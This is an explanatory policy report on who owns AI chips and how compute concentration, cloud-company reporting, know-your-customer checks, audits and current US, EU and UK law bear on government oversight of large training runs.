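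Large developers also have some power over the clouds, and in some cases the two may depend on each other almost equally. Oracle, for example, built its biggest site for OpenAI and would have to find another tenant for about a million H100e if OpenAI left. Amazon built two campuses for Anthropic and earns money from selling access to Claude.

A developer has the most leverage before it signs a contract. Anthropic can't credibly threaten to move spending it has already committed. Either side can end Anthropic's contract with SpaceX at short notice, so Anthropic can leave that deal more easily, but SpaceX can also take back the chips for its own AI models.

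## What ownership shares say about oversight of AI development

The concentration of chip ownership that worries competition authorities could help governments oversee AI development. If a few companies own most of the chips that could be used to train a dangerous model, a regulator has only a few companies to ask about very large training runs. But the regulator also needs to know who is using the chips and for what, which ownership totals don't show.

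### The case for concentration

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that compute is easier to govern than the other things AI developers need, such as data, algorithms and skilled staff. A large training run is easy to detect because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of power. A government can keep physical chips away from someone, which is much harder with a published algorithm. Anyone who can count a company's chips and look up their speed can calculate its compute.

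Sastry and colleagues also point out that very few companies make the chips. They mainly discuss manufacturers such as TSMC and its supplier ASML, but they also mention the large cloud companies. Chips are easier to record at the point of sale when there are few manufacturers. Tracking them after the sale is easier if they have few owners. A reporting rule for the five hyperscalers would have covered 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Adding CoreWeave and xAI would have raised this to 78%.

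*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that cloud companies could act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. Airlines already play a similar role when they keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding to people who break certain rules. A cloud company could record how much compute each customer uses, check customers' identities and cut off those who break the law. It could also protect AI models from theft.

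Cloud companies already have much of the information needed for oversight, because they bill customers for chip time. Heim and colleagues think billing records and basic hardware data are probably enough to tell training from inference and to work out how much compute a job used. This information doesn't show what data a customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. A regulator could learn from a cloud company that a very large training run took place, but not whether the resulting model was dangerous.

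Supporters also argue that the burden would be small. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so only once or twice a year. The burden will stay small only if regulators keep raising the compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, when many will be far behind the frontier.

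### The case against

Regulators would depend on the companies they were trying to oversee for information. A cloud company also earns money from the customers it would have to report or cut off. Sastry and colleagues therefore want regulators to decide who gets access to very large amounts of compute, and cloud companies only to carry out those decisions.

A cloud company is a better check on a developer when the two are independent, but often they aren't. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI used about 3.2 million of the 6.1 million H100e that the five largest developers had at the end of 2025, and their parent companies owned most of the chips they used. For about half of the five developers' compute, then, the owner would be checking its own lab. Heim and colleagues say that the rules should apply to in-house use too, but even if the law required Google to report on DeepMind, Google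 would still have a conflict of interest.

The rest belonged mostly to cloud companies that compete with their customers, invest in them, or both. Google could learn more about Anthropic's training runs from customer checks, and could use a duty to cut off customers as an excuse to exclude a rival. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition because the rules would cover only customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but those customers include the cloud companies' most important AI rivals.

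Concentration can also give companies political power. Sastry and colleagues warn that corporations may try to use the state for their own ends. They wrote in 2024 that compute providers didn't seem to be using their position for political purposes, but that this might change. A government would also find it hard to threaten a hyperscaler with closure if banks, hospitals and government departments relied on its cloud, whereas the same threat to a small neocloud would be much more credible.

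Giving governments more control also carries risks. Sastry and colleagues note that centralised power can help a state suppress dissent, and that hackers could misuse a mechanism for switching off chips remotely. These objections apply more strongly to having cloud companies enforce rules than to requiring them to keep records.

### Who could start a very large training run

An overseer would also want to know which chips a company could join together for the run, what is running now and who could stop it. Ownership totals are most useful for working out who has enough chips to start. The time a run takes is:

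$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{operations in the run}}{\text{number of H100e} \times 1.979 \times 10^{15} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. Assuming 30% utilisation, 100,000 H100e would need:

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{100{,}000 \times 1.979 \times 10^{15} \times 0.3} \approx 8.4 \text{ million seconds} \approx 97 \text{ days}$$

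The next table gives the time on 100,000 H100e for other sizes and levels of utilisation. The 20% column is a reasonable guide for a developer that trains with 16-bit numbers, because an H100's 16-bit peak is half its 8-bit peak.

| Operations in the run | 20% utilisation | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 3 days | 2 days | 1.5 days |
| 10²⁶ | 29 days | 19 days | 15 days |
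| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 146 days | 97 days | 73 days |
| 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 2 years | 16 months | 1 year |

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the last row roughly matches what the trend implies for a year after Grok 4. Epoch AI considers runs longer than about nine months uneconomic. A company with 100,000 H100e could therefore repeat a frontier run from 2025 but would struggle to match one from 2026.

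All seven US companies in the ownership table had more than 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025, enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's. OpenAI and Anthropic also had enough chips, but rented them. A regulator who relied on the table would have included Oracle, which mostly rents out its chips, and missed two of the most important developers.

The "Other" category had about 3.35 million H100e, so at most 33 owners could have had 100,000 each. The actual number must be smaller, because many owners had far less. Tesla reported 120,000 H100e. The 15 neoclouds that CoreWeave says it outweighs had at most 850,000 in total, so no more than eight of them could have had 100,000 each. That leaves about 2.4 million H100e whose owners are mostly unknown, or about 1.7 million if Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is right. A few of these owners could probably have carried out a training run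 the size of Grok 4's, and others could have rented their chips to someone who did.

Some large sites are also outside the reach of US regulators. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 hasn't grown since June 2026, the Huawei site has the equivalent of nearly 80,000 H100 chips, enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about four months.

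Some models need so little compute that ownership data do not help with overseeing them. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-folding model, which took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. At 30% utilisation, 1,000 H100s could train it in under two days. A specialised model of this size could be dangerous, for instance in biology, and many companies and universities could train one.

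### Which chips could work together, and who could stop them

A company's total counts all its chips as one pool, but the chips in a training run need to exchange results quickly, which is easiest when they are the same kind and at one site. Google's total combines TPUs with Nvidia GPUs, which would be hard to use together in one run.

A single data center can complete many large training runs. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest site could complete more than 20 such runs a month, and expected Microsoft's site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

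Developers have also started to spread training over several sites. Google DeepMind reportedly did so for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Pilz and colleagues expect power shortages to make this more common. If they are right, a company's total computing power will become a better guide to what it can train, and satellite images of individual sites will become less useful for judging this.

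Ownership totals and images don't show what the chips are doing. An operator can look for signs of training, such as the sustained high power use that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes. Low internet traffic is another sign, because training chips usually read data stored at the same site, while chips that serve customers need constant internet traffic. These signs become less reliable when a customer splits a training run among several cloud companies.

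Ownership is a better guide to who could stop a training run, because the owner often operates the chips and can cut off access to them. But it can identify the wrong company. The financing vehicle that owns Anthropic's TPUs, for example, doesn't operate them, so a regulator would have to go to the data-centre operator or to Anthropic.

Contracts can also be too slow to stop a training run. SpaceX has to give 90 days' notice to end Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1, but at 30% utilisation the site could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about 35 days. Unless the contract allows SpaceX to suspend access sooner, a regulator would need the legal power to order an immediate stop.

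### Two companies with the same total

Suppose companies A and B each own 500,000 H100e. An ownership table would show them as equal, even if A has all its chips at one site and rents them to a single AI developer, while B has 10,000 at each of 50 sites and uses them to choose which advertisements people see.

| Question | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Who could start a very large run? | Its tenant | B itself |
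| How long would a Grok 4-sized run take at one site? | 19 days | 2.7 years |
| Who knows what is running now? | The tenant, and A to some extent | Only B |
| Who could stop it? | A or the tenant | B |

A regulator should start with A and also speak to A's tenant. But B could also carry out a training run as large as Grok 4's. At 30% utilisation, finishing the run within nine months would take about 36,000 H100e, so B would have to link four of its sites. If slow connections between sites halved utilisation, B would need eight sites. Those eight hold only 16% of B's chips, although taking them away from advertising would cost B revenue.

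Real companies can resemble both. Amazon has a campus in Indiana for Anthropic as well as chips for many other customers, and Meta's AI lab could take over some of the chips that Meta now uses for recommendations.

### Ways to close the gaps

Four kinds of measure could provide the information missing from ownership totals. The costs in the table are rough judgements.

| Measure | What a regulator would learn | Cost | Main risk to privacy or trade secrets |
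|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting by site and user | Who has how many chips, where, and who uses them | Low, since companies have most of the data | Leaks or spying on the regulator |
| Customer identification | Who is behind each large rental | Moderate | Collection of personal details about owners and staff |
| Confidential audits | How much compute each customer has used | High, since auditors need access and expertise | Leaks of a developer's training plans |
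| Chip location checks | Whether chips are where their owner says | Moderate | Disclosure of sensitive sites |

Reports from companies would be the best way to learn who could start a large training run and which chips they could use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that governments should require companies to report their total infrastructure and the performance of their largest systems. If the reports also named each site's main user, they would distinguish one company's use of the chips from another's.

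Reliable reports could also prevent mistakes based on bad estimates. Sastry and colleagues cite the "missile gap", when inflated US estimates of Soviet missiles created pressure to expand the American programme. Epoch AI's first count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was also badly wrong.

A database of everyone's compute would be "a uniquely attractive target for commercial and sovereign espionage", according to Sastry and colleagues. Regulators' staff could also take what they learned about one company to a competitor. A government could reduce these risks by collecting only site totals and the names of the largest users, and by leaving out small sites.

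Customer identification borrows from banks' "know your customer" checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a version in which cloud companies verify a customer's ultimate owners, key staff and stated purpose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a much more intrusive version, meant to let governments pause AI development. Cloud companies would log all use under verified identities and deny large amounts of compute to anyone unverified.

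A customer can avoid a check at one cloud company by splitting its work among several. If it divides a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations equally among four companies, each sees only 5 × 10²⁵, which is below a threshold of 10²⁶. Identification works much better if cloud companies also report large customers to one regulator, which can add up the parts. Reporting by cloud companies does not cover developers that own their chips.

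Audits could cover both rented and in-house chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's compute with this formula:

$$\text{operations used} = \text{peak speed per chip} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{active seconds} \times \text{number of chips}$$

They would check the result against the chip-hours they billed and report it twice a year to BIS or to accredited auditors. This would give a good record of past training runs, but company A's tenant could start and finish a run the size of Grok 4's between two reports.

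Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed a faster method. Cloud companies would count each customer's chip-hours as they accumulate and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. At 30% utilisation, 10²⁶ operations take about 47 million H100-hours, or around $82 million at the $1.75 an hour OpenAI seems to have paid in late 2025. If company A's tenant used all its chips for one run, a warning at half the threshold would come after about two days.

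The count would also include inference, since a customer can use 47 million chip-hours without training anything. After a warning, the cloud company would therefore still have to find out what the customer was doing.

Location checks reveal the least about how chips are used, but they become more valuable when regulators combine them with a register of chip sales. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international register in which manufacturers and resellers record every transfer of advanced AI chips. This would show who is in the "Other" category better than any other measure. It would also give governments a new way to track companies, so Sastry and colleagues say governments should first decide how to prevent misuse and whether to exempt small buyers.

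If a government could introduce only one measure, reporting by site and user would probably be best. It is fairly cheap, covers owners that use their own chips, and would show regulators where audits are worth the expense.

### What the law requires

The United States briefly required some of this under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. Developers had to notify the government before frontier training runs, and companies had to report computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100e. The order also called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

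No federal law imposes a general duty to report compute or identify customers. The November 2026 export rule gives some companies a reason to check for Chinese customers, but it applies to data centres abroad. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It doesn't require cloud companies to report who rents their chips.

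Outsiders can't always tell which models are above that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. To check a developer's figure, a regulator would need records from the developer or its cloud company.

Bills in Congress focus more on developers than on chip owners. A House bill from June would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) says another bill could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, including one that would require outside audits of developers, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none had reached the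 House floor.

An environmental bill comes closer to requiring reports by site. It would require AI data centres above 50 MW to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). If the 50 MW refers to IT power, a site at the threshold could power about 34,000 H100s, or B200s with the compute of 61,000 H100s. The bill would therefore cover most sites that could complete a Grok 4-sized run on their own within nine months. It would miss many neocloud sites, since CoreWeave's averaged 11 MW at the end of 2024.

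The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training compute passes 10²⁵ operations, and to document how much compute it used. These duties fall on the developer, so they don't create an independent record from the cloud company. A separate EU energy law requires data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power, enough for about 340 H100s, to report their owner, operator, municipality and installed power. They don't have to report the type of chips or their customers' names.

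The UK has no law that makes AI developers report large training runs or makes cloud companies identify the customers behind them.
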